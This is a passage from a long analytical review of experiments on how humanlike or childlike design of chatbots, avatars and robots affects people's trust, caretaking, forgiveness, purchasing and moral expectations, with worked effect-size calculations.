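The largest recent experiment gives much less support to the idea that human-likeness increases trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) at Google Research had 3,500 people chat with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in their own languages. The conversations lasted about four minutes and covered everyday topics such as food.

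Their first study, of 1,100 people in ten countries, only measured how human-like people found the chatbot, from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like). The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. This is a medium difference (*d* ≈ 0.57), with standard deviations of about 1.2. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between heavy and light users of AI. They rose with age until around the late forties, then fell.

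The researchers also asked people to say in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. If these answers are a good guide, a slow or irregular reply may add as much to a chatbot's human-likeness as a portrait does.

The second study, the experiment, had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. It varied the chatbot's design and sociability independently, which gave four versions. With the human-like design, the chatbot had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, used emojis and varied the length and speed of its replies. With the machine-like design, it had a robot emoji and replied quickly in an even, neutral style. The sociable versions were warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted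 to the user's style, while the unsociable versions kept to facts and the task.

The version combining human-like design and sociability scored 0.386 points higher for human-likeness than the most machine-like version, or about a third of a standard deviation. Design alone raised the rating by 0.204 and sociability alone by 0.181. These add up to 0.385, so neither seems to strengthen the other's effect. Neither design nor sociability made the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

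The researchers measured trust with questions and with a trust game. Each participant received 100 points that were worth real money and could send any number of them, *x*, to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot then decided how many, *y*, to return. The participant ended up with

(100 − *x*) + *y*,

so sending points paid off only if the chatbot returned more than a third of what it received. People sent practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (*d* = 0.002). With about 600 people per version, the experiment was large enough to rule out even a small effect of 0.2. The answers to the questions about trust showed no general increase either. People did send more messages to the most human-like version (*d* = 0.25), so the design affected how much they talked to it but not how far they trusted it.

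Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether a system seems capable and seems to share the user's goals, and their changes affected neither impression. The game may also have made it hard for any effect to appear, because participants were told in the instructions that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, and a friendly name is weak evidence against such an explicit warning.

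The results also differed by country. The combined version seemed significantly more human-like in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians who used human-like versions were more likely to want to use the chatbot again, to see it as a friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with the human-like design but a factual manner had the opposite effect on all three. Perhaps a name and emojis without warmth seemed fake to Japanese users.

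These differences are only suggestive. Each country had about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.4 or more. The researchers also compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. Even if human-likeness had no effect anywhere, about five of these comparisons would look significant by chance.

The only visual elements of the experiment's human-like design were an emoji and a name, so the finding that trust did not rise applies to text chatbots with a human manner. The experiment did not test whether a moving, speaking face would affect trust.

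### Whether it helps to know that it is a machine

Participants in both studies knew they were talking to a chatbot. In the first, the researchers had also instructed the chatbot not to claim a body or emotions. Even so, about 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious. Knowing that something is an AI doesn't stop people from describing it in human terms, as the Computers Are Social Actors approach predicts.

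It is less clear that three quarters of them believed they had met a conscious being. When people explained their impressions in their own words, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Most had probably not considered the question until they saw it in the survey, and some may have taken "conscious" to mean attentive or aware of the conversation. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis based on experiments with videos, found that people attribute much the same kind of mind to artificial agents regardless of their appearance, but see it as different from a human mind. If so, a user can call a chatbot conscious without thinking its mind is like a person's.

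Everyone in the ten-country study knew they were talking to an AI, so the study can't show how much that knowledge matters. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 492 participants exchanged personal questions and answers by text, following a procedure designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The replies came from either humans or a language model, and the researchers varied whether participants were told their partner was a human or an AI. In the emotionally engaging conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to the humans, but only when they thought the AI was human. The label therefore affects how close people feel to a partner, even though it doesn't stop them from attributing human qualities to a machine.

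### Realistic faces and the uncanny valley

Baake, Schmitt and Metag (2025), in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, showed 491 people in Germany a one-minute video in which an avatar explained research on gene therapy for colour blindness. The avatar was male or female, and either realistic, with detailed skin, or more cartoonish. Every version used the same script. The researchers did not label the videos as AI-generated, and only afterwards asked participants whether they thought the speaker was AI-generated.

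Drawing on the uncanny valley hypothesis, the researchers had expected people to trust the cartoon-like avatars more. In fact people rated the realistic ones higher on expertise, on integrity and on benevolence, which is close to what this literature otherwise calls warmth. The published effect sizes are in partial eta squared (*η*²), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that realism accounts for once other factors have been allowed for. With two groups of similar size, an approximate conversion is

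*d* ≈ 2√(*η*² / (1 − *η*²)).

The values of 0.011, 0.026 and 0.041 then come to about 0.2 for expertise, 0.3 for integrity and 0.4 for benevolence. A more lifelike face mainly made the speaker seem better-intentioned, and only slightly more expert. This is notable because the video was about genetics, where one might expect viewers to care most about expertise.

Realism had a small effect on expertise ratings, and it seems to have helped only the woman. The cartoon-like man had the highest rating of all four avatars (3.91 out of 5) and the cartoon-like woman the lowest (3.44). Each version was also a single video, so one avatar may have been rated higher because it was better-looking or more smoothly animated.

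The result is weaker evidence against the uncanny valley than it first appears, because the "realistic" avatars may not have looked human enough to fall into it. Viewers rated their realism at an average of 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.07 for the cartoon-like avatars, so the realistic ones could still be on the first slope of Mori's curve.

There is better evidence for the initial rise in liking than for the drop after it. In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs combined 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. They confirmed that people like robots better as human-likeness rises from low to medium, but describe earlier findings on the drop as inconclusive. Some studies do find one. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) report a banking experiment that varied only how human-like an agent looked.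 People's sense of risk changed direction as human-likeness increased, rather than steadily rising or falling.

*Do not fear your robot overlords* tested in two experiments whether unease about an almost-human face makes people more careful about what they are told. Participants watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement that contained misleading details. A robot had supposedly written the statement, and the robot looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two. Its appearance made no difference to how much the false details misled participants, even when the researchers drew attention to how much participants trusted the robot.

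### Familiar faces

An avatar can also resemble somebody the user knows. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find 'familiar' AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* describes a virtual reality experiment in which people talked to two AI characters about game development. One looked and sounded like a game development professor they knew, and the other looked generic. Both had the same knowledge, but people rated the familiar one as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likable.

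Siqi Guo, one of the researchers, says that people recognised avatars mainly by a few distinctive features, such as thick black glasses, a beret or a characteristic hairstyle. Guo also says that some people recognised themselves in an avatar and felt more immersed once they heard what they took to be their own voice. A company that holds a user's photographs and voice recordings could therefore easily make an avatar seem familiar.

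It is hard to say how much of this effect comes from familiarity itself. The professor knew about game development and his students had seen him demonstrate it, so they may have trusted the avatar because they trusted his expertise. Testing an avatar of someone equally familiar but known to be ignorant of the subject, such as a student's younger brother, would help to separate the two explanations.

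### A photograph, a name or a manner of speaking

Reani and colleagues compared a face with other human features in one experiment. They had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, its name was either David or a bot number, and it wrote either in a warm, conversational way or like a machine. The experiment used all eight combinations.

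Writing style had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed (*d* = 0.18). The photograph had a smaller, borderline effect (*d* = 0.13), and the name had almost no effect. None of the three, alone or in combination, significantly changed how much people trusted the adviser. But people who saw the adviser as more human also trusted it more. Perceived human-likeness correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust, which concerns ability and reliability, and at 0.59 with affective trust, which concerns care and goodwill.

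These results can both hold because the photograph changed so little. Suppose that seeing the adviser as human really does cause trust, and that the whole correlation reflects this. The photograph's effect on affective trust would then be about

0.13 × 0.59 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations,

and its effect on cognitive trust about 0.05. With about 630 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 or more. So the photograph may have increased trust by an amount too small to detect, and probably too small to matter much.

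The correlation may not be causal, because someone who is generous with ratings or enjoys chatbots will tend to score an adviser highly on everything. The same caution applies to *Calm beats cute*, a study of companion robots that appear to breathe, which found that people who thought a robot more human-like also rated it more trustworthy. *Talking body* describes research on personal assistants in which human-likeness had no direct effect on trust, but made people like the assistant more or find it better suited to the task, which in turn went with more trust.

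Reani and colleagues mainly studied how risky the investment seemed. People who saw the adviser as more human had more cognitive trust in it, and those with more cognitive trust thought the investment less risky. Apart from this link through trust, people who saw the adviser as more human thought the investment slightly riskier. Which of these opposite tendencies was stronger depended on how much people said they knew about finance.

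Among people with little financial knowledge, each extra point of perceived human-likeness on a seven-point scale lowered perceived risk by 0.093 points through cognitive trust and raised it directly by 0.042 points, though the direct effect was not significant. Among knowledgeable people, the figures were 0.060 and 0.161. On balance, people with little financial knowledge who saw the adviser as more human would be slightly less worried by its advice, while knowledgeable people would be slightly more worried. Both effects are tiny, but these averages understate the problem with a product that reassures only the people least able to judge its advice.

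*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examines a chatbot's warmth, competence and empathy rather than its appearance. In the experiment, 115 people, mostly students, each had 18 exchanges with a text chatbot about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for half of them, and its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling) for the others. The table shows how ratings on seven-point scales changed when the researchers raised each quality from its lowest level to its highest.

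| Quality raised | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no significant change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant change |

Competence increased people's trust in the chatbot but not how human it seemed, whereas affective empathy increased only how human it seemed. Competence also increased trust almost four times as much as warmth did, although the difference between the lowest and highest levels may not have been the same for both traits. Most of the improvement came between the lowest and middle levels, so designers gain little by making a fairly warm chatbot extremely warm.

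Experiments with robots have had similar results. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, people watched videos of a robot advising a player in a shell game, where a ball is hidden under one of several cups. They trusted the robot more when it behaved warmly, and making it more human-like didn't change this effect. The researchers note that they used the same robot throughout, so the difference in human-likeness was slight.

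Human features may also need to match one another. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* found that nonverbal cues alone made a chatbot seem less human, but made it seem more human when combined with human language or a human identity. An expressive face could likewise make a system that writes impersonally seem less human.

### Why the results differ

The trust people report in a system often differs from the trust they show in their behavior. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Lee and Nass on whether people conform to the opinions of others, who appeared as plain text boxes, stick figures or fully animated characters. Participants rated the animated characters as the most trustworthy and competent, but conformed most to the text boxes. In the self-driving car experiment, by contrast, people were calmer with Iris but did not report significantly more trust.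 Neither kind of measure can replace the other, and the results of the meta-analyses depend on the mix of measures in their studies.

Nearly all of these results come from first meetings, such as a one-minute video or a four-minute chat, when people have little to judge by except the presentation. Someone who has used an assistant for months knows whether its advice tends to work. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens* found that, even in short videos, people may base their trust more on an agent's performance than on its human-like looks or behaviour. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms, and concluded that customers may be sceptical of them but value their performance. These findings give a reason, besides fading novelty, to expect an avatar's effect to shrink with use, at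 least where users can see whether the system was right. The effect might last much longer for advice that people can't easily check, such as whether a mole looks harmless.

Culture probably explains some of the differences, but researchers disagree about how. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot studies, concludes that human-likeness affects trust more in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and less in more individualistic countries. The ten-country experiment found a negative response to some human-like features in Japan and the clearest positive response in Brazil, so "Eastern" may be too broad a category to predict how people in any one country will react. The methods also differ, since the meta-analysis examined the correlation between human-likeness and trust across many studies, while the experiment changed a chatbot's design and measured the result.

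Control over the system might also affect trust. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders as they talked to it. People saw the chatbot as more human-like and reported more trust. They also valued being able to control it, and that alone might explain the increase in trust.

The studies also differ in whether the system deserved more trust. Participants in the car experiment rode in a vehicle that drove well and did not cause its crash, so greater calm was reasonable. Those in the experiments on deteriorating advice would have done better to lose trust quickly. When researchers change only the presentation, any extra trust is unearned, though not always excessive. A patient who ignores a reliable medical assistant because it looks impersonal could benefit from a friendlier face, but the same face on an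 unreliable assistant could lead her to take the wrong medicine.

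## Experiments on cute and childlike machines

In most experiments on human-likeness, the machine looked or sounded like an adult. If Lorenz was right about the baby schema, a childlike machine should also make people want to look after it. Researchers have usually tested this by asking people to rate pictures. Only a few have changed how a machine looks or sounds and recorded what people did with it.

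### Ratings of 251 robots

*The ‘Aww’ Factor* (Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of all 251 robots in ABOT, a database of photographs of robots with some human features. In one survey, 156 people rated how cute each robot was, from 1 to 7, and how strongly it made them feel each of nine emotions, such as delight, sympathy or irritation. In another, 152 people said how much they would like to take care of each robot and how likely they would be to help or protect it. Each person saw about 50 photographs, so about 30 people answered each question about each robot.

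The researchers then averaged the answers for each robot. Cuteness correlated with positive emotions at 0.94, with caretaking tendency at 0.77 and with negative emotions at −0.77.

The figure of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people rated cuteness and emotion for the same picture, and someone who calls a robot extremely cute is unlikely to deny finding it delightful. The link between cuteness and caretaking is better evidence because separate groups gave those two ratings, so a cheerful or generous participant couldn't have raised both.

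Perugia and colleagues also compared cuteness with information that earlier studies had gathered about the same photographs.

| Property of the robot | Correlation with cuteness |
|---|---|
| How old it seems | −0.64 |
| Having a face | 0.24 |
| Having eyes | 0.20 |
| Seeming feminine | 0.13 |
| Having a mouth | 0.00 |
| Having arms, legs or a torso | −0.03 |
| Seeming masculine | −0.06 |
| Human-likeness | −0.10 |
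| Having skin, hair or similar surface features | −0.18 |

Only the correlations with age and with having a face were statistically significant. People found robots cuter when the robots seemed younger, as the baby schema predicts, but not when they looked more human. This is a good reason to treat childlikeness and human-likeness as separate traits.

The correlation between cuteness and human-likeness could also be close to zero if cuteness rose with human-likeness up to a point and then fell, as the uncanny valley hypothesis might suggest. The weak results for eyes and mouths don't count against Lorenz, since the database records whether a robot has eyes but not how large they are.

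### Averages, individuals and causes

People disagreed a great deal about which robots were cute. The reliability of a single person's rating was only 0.225, which means that stable differences between the robots accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in individual answers. The rest came from differences in taste, from how generously each person used the scale, and from chance. Averaging cancels out much of this. For an average over *k* people, the reliability should be

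*k* × 0.225 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.225).

With 31 people this comes to 0.90, and Perugia and colleagues found 0.899.

Correlations between averages are therefore much higher than correlations between individual answers. If people disagree about caretaking as much as they do about cuteness, a robot's average cuteness should correlate with one new person's wish to take care of it at about

0.77 × √(0.225 / 0.90) ≈ 0.39.

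Squared, this correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation, compared with 59% for the averages. A company choosing a mascot for a million customers can reasonably use the larger figure, but that figure doesn't mean that almost any given customer will feel protective.

The researchers also wanted to know whether cuteness is linked to caretaking directly or through emotion. They used a mediation model, which splits an overall association into a part that runs through other measurements and a part that doesn't. A robot that was one point cuter scored 0.56 points higher on positive emotions and 0.43 points lower on negative ones. Each extra point of positive emotion went with 0.49 more points of caretaking, and each extra point of negative emotion with 0.32 fewer. A direct link of 0.21 remained, so the total was

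0.21 + (0.56 × 0.49) + (−0.43 × −0.32) ≈ 0.21 + 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.62.

On this model, about two thirds of the link between cuteness and caretaking runs through emotion.

The model can't show that cuteness causes any of this. It has enough free links to reproduce any set of correlations exactly, so its good fit isn't evidence that it's correct. A model in which wanting to care for a robot makes it look cuter would fit just as well. The robots also differed in many ways besides cuteness. Cute ones may tend to be smaller or more brightly coloured, and people may want to look after small things whether or not they find them cute. Perugia and colleagues call for experiments that change a robot's cuteness while keeping everything else the same.

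### Changing a robot's face

Some researchers had already altered childlike features, though most measured trustworthiness rather than care. Perugia and colleagues review several of these experiments. In one, Chen and Jia (2023) edited photographs of five real robots, much as Glocker and colleagues had edited photographs of babies. For each robot, they used the original face, a version with more infant-like proportions and a version with less infant-like proportions.

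The 175 participants rated the more babyish versions 4.82 for trustworthiness on average, the originals 4.78 and the less babyish versions 4.68. The difference between the two extremes was statistically significant but very small, with a *d* of roughly 0.15, estimated from the published standard errors. Most of that difference came from the lower ratings of the less babyish versions, since making the original robots more babyish barely raised their ratings.

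For one robot, Flobi, exaggeration lowered the trustworthiness score from 4.61 to 4.29. Flobi's designers had modelled it on a little girl, and Chen and Jia suspect that viewers tolerate exaggeration in an abstract face but find it disturbing in one that already resembles a real child. The study used only five robots, so this is a guess, but it fits the earlier prediction that a realistic child avatar would be harder to get right than a cartoon.

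Facial expression may matter as much as proportions. When Chen and Jia collected ratings of 99 unedited robot faces, trustworthiness correlated at 0.48 with how babyish a face looked and at 0.54 with how positive its emotion seemed. A designer who enlarges a mascot's eyes may unintentionally make it look happier too.

Song and colleagues likewise found that people rated robots with baby schema features as more trustworthy. When Berque and colleagues had participants create virtual robots, people thought the ones with baby schema features were cuter, more approachable and less intimidating, but no more trustworthy. An experiment can easily miss an effect as small as the one Chen and Jia found, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. Studies more consistently find that childlike robots seem friendlier and less threatening.

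All of these results are ratings from participants who had nothing at stake. The ratings measure how trustworthy a robot looks, but not whether people would give it money in a trust game or let it into their homes.

### Childlike avatars on a screen

In *The Trusted Caregiver*, Hu (2024) looked for a face that older people would trust in a virtual care assistant. Hu created 729 versions of the face of a girl aged four to six by combining three settings for each of six features. The 162 participants, whose average age was 69, each rated nine of the faces on how reliable, sincere, honest, trustworthy and persuasive the girl looked.

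Eye size made no significant difference. Faces with a small mouth scored 5.49 out of 7, against 5.03 for a medium mouth and 5.05 for a large one, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Wide-set eyes scored higher than close-set eyes (5.38 against 5.07), even though Hu describes babies' eyes as relatively close together. So making a face's proportions more like an infant's did not always increase trust. However, another 36 older people thought the three most trusted faces looked far more like a typical babyface overall than the three least trusted ones (5.07 against 2.66 out of 7).

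Since every face belonged to a child, the study doesn't show whether older people would trust a child avatar more than an adult one. Hu also asked about "the girl" rather than an AI system, because many participants had little experience with the internet (over a third had never used a mobile phone). Participants may have been judging a child's honesty, which has little to do with whether a care assistant gives good advice about medicines.

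Lieber-Milo, Amichai-Hamburger and colleagues (2024), in *Cuteness in avatar design*, compared childlike avatars with adult ones. They showed still pictures to 305 students in Israel and 180 in Japan. Each student saw three cute avatars with enlarged eyes and cheeks and a small nose and mouth, and three realistic adults. Each set of three had one white, one Asian and one Black avatar. The students rated the cute avatars as cuter, more likeable, more approachable and more pleasant, and said they felt more positive while looking at them.

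The published effects are small. The largest, for approachability, had a partial eta squared of 0.032, or about 3% of the variation in ratings, and those for the other questions ranged from 0.009 to 0.017. The effect sizes are also hard to interpret because they may measure something other than the difference between cute and adult faces. A comparison of cute and adult avatars has one degree of freedom, meaning one independent difference to test, but the published tests have two, as a comparison among the three ethnic versions would.

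Culture affected which cute avatar people preferred. Japanese students gave the white avatar higher cuteness ratings than Israeli students did (3.40 against 3.16 out of 5), while Israeli students gave higher ratings to the Asian avatar (3.23 against 3.02) and the Black avatar (3.06 against 2.76). Gender may explain part of the difference, because most of the Israeli students were women, most of the Japanese students were men, and each student saw only avatars of their own gender. Even the preferred avatars scored not much above the middle of the scale, so a face can have the features on Lorenz's list and still seem only moderately cute.

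The students rated a "VR character", which on many platforms represents another person. As in Hu's study, the participants were not deciding how much to trust a machine.

### Baby-like bodies, voices and behaviour

The strongest evidence on care comes from *Baby schema in human-robot physical interaction* (Feng, Yamato and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which people handled soft robotic toys without faces. According to Perugia and colleagues, each participant spent a minute with each of five toys, which differed in how baby-like their shape and voice were. The researchers filmed the sessions and counted what participants did. A childlike body and an infant-like voice led to more caregiving and less unsupportive behaviour. The gains shrank as the toys became more realistic, so a rough likeness to a baby may be enough to produce most of the effect.

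This experiment measured behaviour and changed the robots directly, so it supports a causal claim that the survey of 251 robots can't. Its main weakness is that a soft, baby-shaped toy is easy to hold like a baby, so some of the care may have come from how it fitted in people's arms rather than from a wish to protect it. People also knew what they were expected to do with a doll, and a minute is too short to tell whether they would still do it in the second week.

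Four of the five researchers had earlier built HIRO, a baby-sized robot for older people with dementia. *A Minimal Design of a Human Infant Presence* (Sumioka, Yamato and colleagues, 2021) describes it as having an abstract body, no facial features and the recorded voice of a real infant. The design is meant to give only the most basic signs of a baby and let the person imagine the rest. This suggests that research on avatars may put too much weight on the face. Apps can easily use a child's voice too, although they can't give users anything to hold.

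Cuteness also depends on what a robot is doing. In *Is two cuter than one?*, Shiomi, Hayashi and Nittono (2023) asked 162 people in Japan to rate photographs of a small robot called Sota from 0 to 10 for *kawaii*, a Japanese word close in meaning to "cute". Sota scored 6.58 alone and 6.54 beside an identical robot that was not interacting with it, but 6.99 when the two were looking at and touching each other. Photographs of children and even of cherries showed a similar pattern. The effect also appeared in eight-second videos, which another 179 people rated, and in a third experiment two robots were rated cuter than any other number up to ten. The robot's features stayed the same throughout, so a company could make a mascot cuter by showing it interacting with another one.

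### Using, buying and forgiving

In *The impact of the cuteness of service robots on consumers' interaction willingness*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2024) reported three experiments, mostly with women of about 20. In the first two, with 77 and 142 people, participants were more willing to interact with a cuter robot. The second experiment indicated that this was because they expected the interaction to be more pleasant.

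The third experiment, with 170 people, compared services that people use for pleasure, such as entertainment or friendly conversation, with practical ones, such as financial advice. Cuteness increased willingness to interact with the services used for pleasure, but not with the practical ones. If the four groups were of similar size, each had just over 40 people, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.6 or more. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect for practical services. Still, the pattern fits the earlier prediction that a childlike face would help a companion app more than an adviser.

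Cuteness may also matter less after the first meeting. Perugia and colleagues summarise a study of travel services in which Maeiro and colleagues found that cuteness affected people's initial interest in service robots but not whether they accepted them. Acceptance depended on how useful people thought the robots were. Perugia and colleagues also point to cute home robots, such as Jibo and Kuri, that failed commercially.

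In *The cuter, the better?*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied purchases of voice assistants. They showed 284 Chinese users an advertisement for an assistant called Xiaoxin, which welcomes its owner home and plays a birthday song. Depending on the version of the advertisement, Xiaoxin looked like an ordinary speaker, a speaker with round eyes or a cat. Users rated the cat the cutest and the ordinary speaker the least cute, but the design accounted for only 4% of the variation in their ratings.

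People who thought Xiaoxin cuter were also more inclined to buy it (*r* = 0.57). As in the investment experiment, some of this correlation may come from people who like such products in general. Suppose, generously, that cuteness caused the whole correlation and that the design affected buying only through cuteness. The design would then account for about

0.041 × 0.57² ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3% of the variation in people's intention to buy. Nobody in the study spent any money, so the effect on actual sales could be smaller still.

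The link between cuteness and a stronger sense of being in someone's company was also weaker among people who worried more that the assistant would fail. The coefficient was about 0.56 for people with average worries, 0.31 for those one standard deviation above average, and 0.80 for those one standard deviation below. Yu and colleagues suggest that worried customers may take a cute design as a sign that the product is less capable.

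When a system fails, a cute appearance seems to soften the reaction. Lieber-Milo and colleagues describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2021) in which people were more tolerant of a service failure when the avatar was cute. In the research that Zhang and Liu review, people also trust cute avatars more and become more attached to them. Cute language can have a similar effect. In experiments with customer-service chatbots, acting cute calmed customers after a failure, though less so when the failure was serious. The babyfaced executive in the drug-company experiments likewise lost his advantage when a fifth of the drug's users had headaches.

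Forgiving a chatbot for booking the wrong table does little harm. Forgiveness is riskier when an assistant often makes small errors, because users who forgive each one may not report any, and the company then has less reason to fix the cause. These experiments measured only how customers felt after a single failure, so they don't show whether this happens.

### Carefulness, indulgence and cheating

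Cuteness can also change how people behave in tasks unrelated to the machine. Nittono and colleagues found that people who had looked at cute pictures of animals became more careful and did better at tasks requiring close attention. Perugia and colleagues cite this as evidence that cuteness affects behaviour. It is more direct evidence than most because Nittono and colleagues measured performance instead of asking people how they felt.

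There may be more than one kind of cuteness, however. PsyPost's *Too cute to resist* (2014) describes consumer research that found that baby-like features, such as chubby cheeks and large eyes, make some people more restrained, whereas playful, whimsical products encourage indulgence. Studies of "cute" machines often combine the two. For example, a speaker with round eyes is baby-like, and adding cat's ears and having it sing happy birthday makes it whimsical too. A company selling extras through an app would presumably prefer whimsical designs, because they make people less careful.

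The same problem arises with cute language. In *Can cuteness soften my anxiety?*, customers felt a stronger sense of company with a service robot that talked cutely than with one that talked competently. This sense of company was associated with more positive emotion and greater willingness to accept the robot. But a robot that talks cutely might come across as a small child or as a joker, so customers might respond to it for quite different reasons.

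In the most surprising finding about conduct, Zhang and Liu report that a chatbot's cute language made consumers behave less ethically by improving their moral self-concept, which is how good a person they believe themselves to be. The likely explanation is moral licensing. After being kind to a sweet-sounding assistant, a customer may feel that she has shown herself to be a good person and so allow herself to exaggerate a refund claim. Much of the other research on cuteness and morality concerns good deeds, such as giving to charity or recycling, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It also concerns only language, and a cute face might not have the same effect.

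If the finding holds up, users of childlike machines could feel kinder and behave worse at the same time. This complicates the usual worry that such machines exploit people's kindness. A company that measured only how warmly its customers felt towards the assistant would miss the worse behaviour.

### Who responds most

The survey of 251 robots has the most detailed information on individual differences. Perugia and colleagues found that participants were more inclined to take care of the robots if they were older, had more empathic concern (a tendency to feel for others in trouble), or were more prone to anthropomorphise. The researchers measured the tendency to anthropomorphise with questions such as to what extent the average robot is conscious. The coefficients were between 0.14 and 0.22, so none of these traits predicts much alone.

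People who anthropomorphised more found the robots cuter but also reported more negative emotions. Someone who readily sees a mind in a machine may find one robot adorable and another creepy. Among people with more empathic concern, cuteness was linked slightly more strongly to positive emotions and to fewer negative ones.

Women did not show a stronger tendency than men to take care of robots, whereas in the experiment with baby photographs, the most babyish faces increased only women's wish to give care. Women appeared to find the robots cuter, but this difference from men disappeared once the researchers controlled for empathic concern, on which women averaged 5.78 and men 4.87 on a seven-point scale. In the experiments on customer-service chatbots, baby-like cuteness worked better with women and whimsical cuteness with men, so the kind of cuteness may explain some of the inconsistent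 results on gender.

The age result may not apply to elderly people. Participants in the caretaking survey were 33.5 years old on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 years, so the "older" ones were mostly in their forties and fifties. Perugia and colleagues are concerned about people with dementia and children, because both groups are more prone to anthropomorphise and less aware of what a robot can do, but the surveys did not study either group. HIRO is intended for older people with dementia, and encouraging them to care for the robot may relieve their loneliness but could also mislead them.

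## Experiments on what people expect a childlike AI to do

People can find a robot adorable without having any opinion about how it will behave, so researchers have to ask for predictions to learn whether a childlike appearance changes expectations. In October 2026, Zhang and Liu asked 858 Chinese university students for such predictions using the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one.

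### Who would divert the trolley

All three experiments followed the same steps. Students first said whether they would divert the trolley themselves. They then read a version in which they were helpless bystanders and a decision-maker in a control room could throw the switch. They saw the decision-maker's name or picture, rated their impressions, and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the decision-maker would divert the trolley.

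In the first experiment, the decision-maker was the railway worker, with either the childish doubled name or the plain one. In the second, it was a man with either the babyish or the mature face used for the chief executive in the drug-company experiments. In the third, it was an AI system, which students saw as a still picture of either a cute or less cute avatar.

| Decision-maker | Students | Estimate, childlike version | Estimate, other version | Effect size *d* |
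|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 205 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 0.38 |
| Human face | 307 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 0.62 |
| AI avatar | 346 | 62.8 | 71.8 | 0.39 |

(The estimates in the table allow for what students said they would do themselves. The effect sizes don't.)

An effect of 0.39 is modest. If the answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen student who saw the cute avatar would give a lower estimate than one who saw the other avatar about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the avatar made no difference. On average, students still thought the cute avatar was more likely than not to kill the one person.

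Students' own choices also affected their predictions. In the first experiment, those who would divert the trolley gave estimates about 17 points higher than those who wouldn't, a larger gap than between the two names. But students' own choices accounted for only about 2% of the variation in estimates for the AI avatar, compared with 18% for the names and 11% for the faces. Students seem to have been less ready to assume that an AI would act as they would.

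### Why warmth doesn't explain the result

Zhang and Liu expected warmth to be the explanation. In earlier research, people judged someone who refused to harm one person to save others as warmer but less competent. It was reasonable to guess that people would also make the reverse inference and expect a warm-looking decision-maker to refuse.

The first half of this explanation held up. Students rated the cute avatar 4.56 out of 7 for warmth and the other one 3.70. The second half failed, because students who found an avatar warmer thought it *more* likely to divert the trolley. Each extra point of warmth went with about 2.3 more points on the estimate. By this route, the cute avatar's extra warmth should have raised its estimate by about 1.9 points, yet its estimate was 9 points lower. Something else must therefore have lowered it by about

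9.0 + 1.9 = 10.9 points.

The experiment with human faces had the same problem. Competence did not help either, because students saw no significant difference in competence between the two faces or between the two avatars.

Warmth may be linked to intervention because most of the students thought diverting the trolley was the kind thing to do, since it saves four more people than it kills. About 60% of those in the avatar experiment said they would divert it. If this explanation is right, the link should be strongest among students who would intervene themselves, and should weaken or reverse among the others. Zhang and Liu have made their data public, so this could be tested.

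### Harmless, passive or not serious

The result is consistent with perceived innocence, but diverting the trolley is both the only way to kill someone in this dilemma and the only way to act. A student would therefore give a low estimate whether they thought the cute avatar was too gentle to kill or too indecisive to act before the trolley passed.

The students' predictions don't even imply that the cute avatar would cause a better outcome. If *p* is the chance that the decision-maker diverts the trolley, the expected number of deaths is

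1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

This comes to about 2.5 deaths with the cute avatar and 2.1 with the other. So students expected the cute avatar to be slightly less "harmless", if that means fewer people get hurt.

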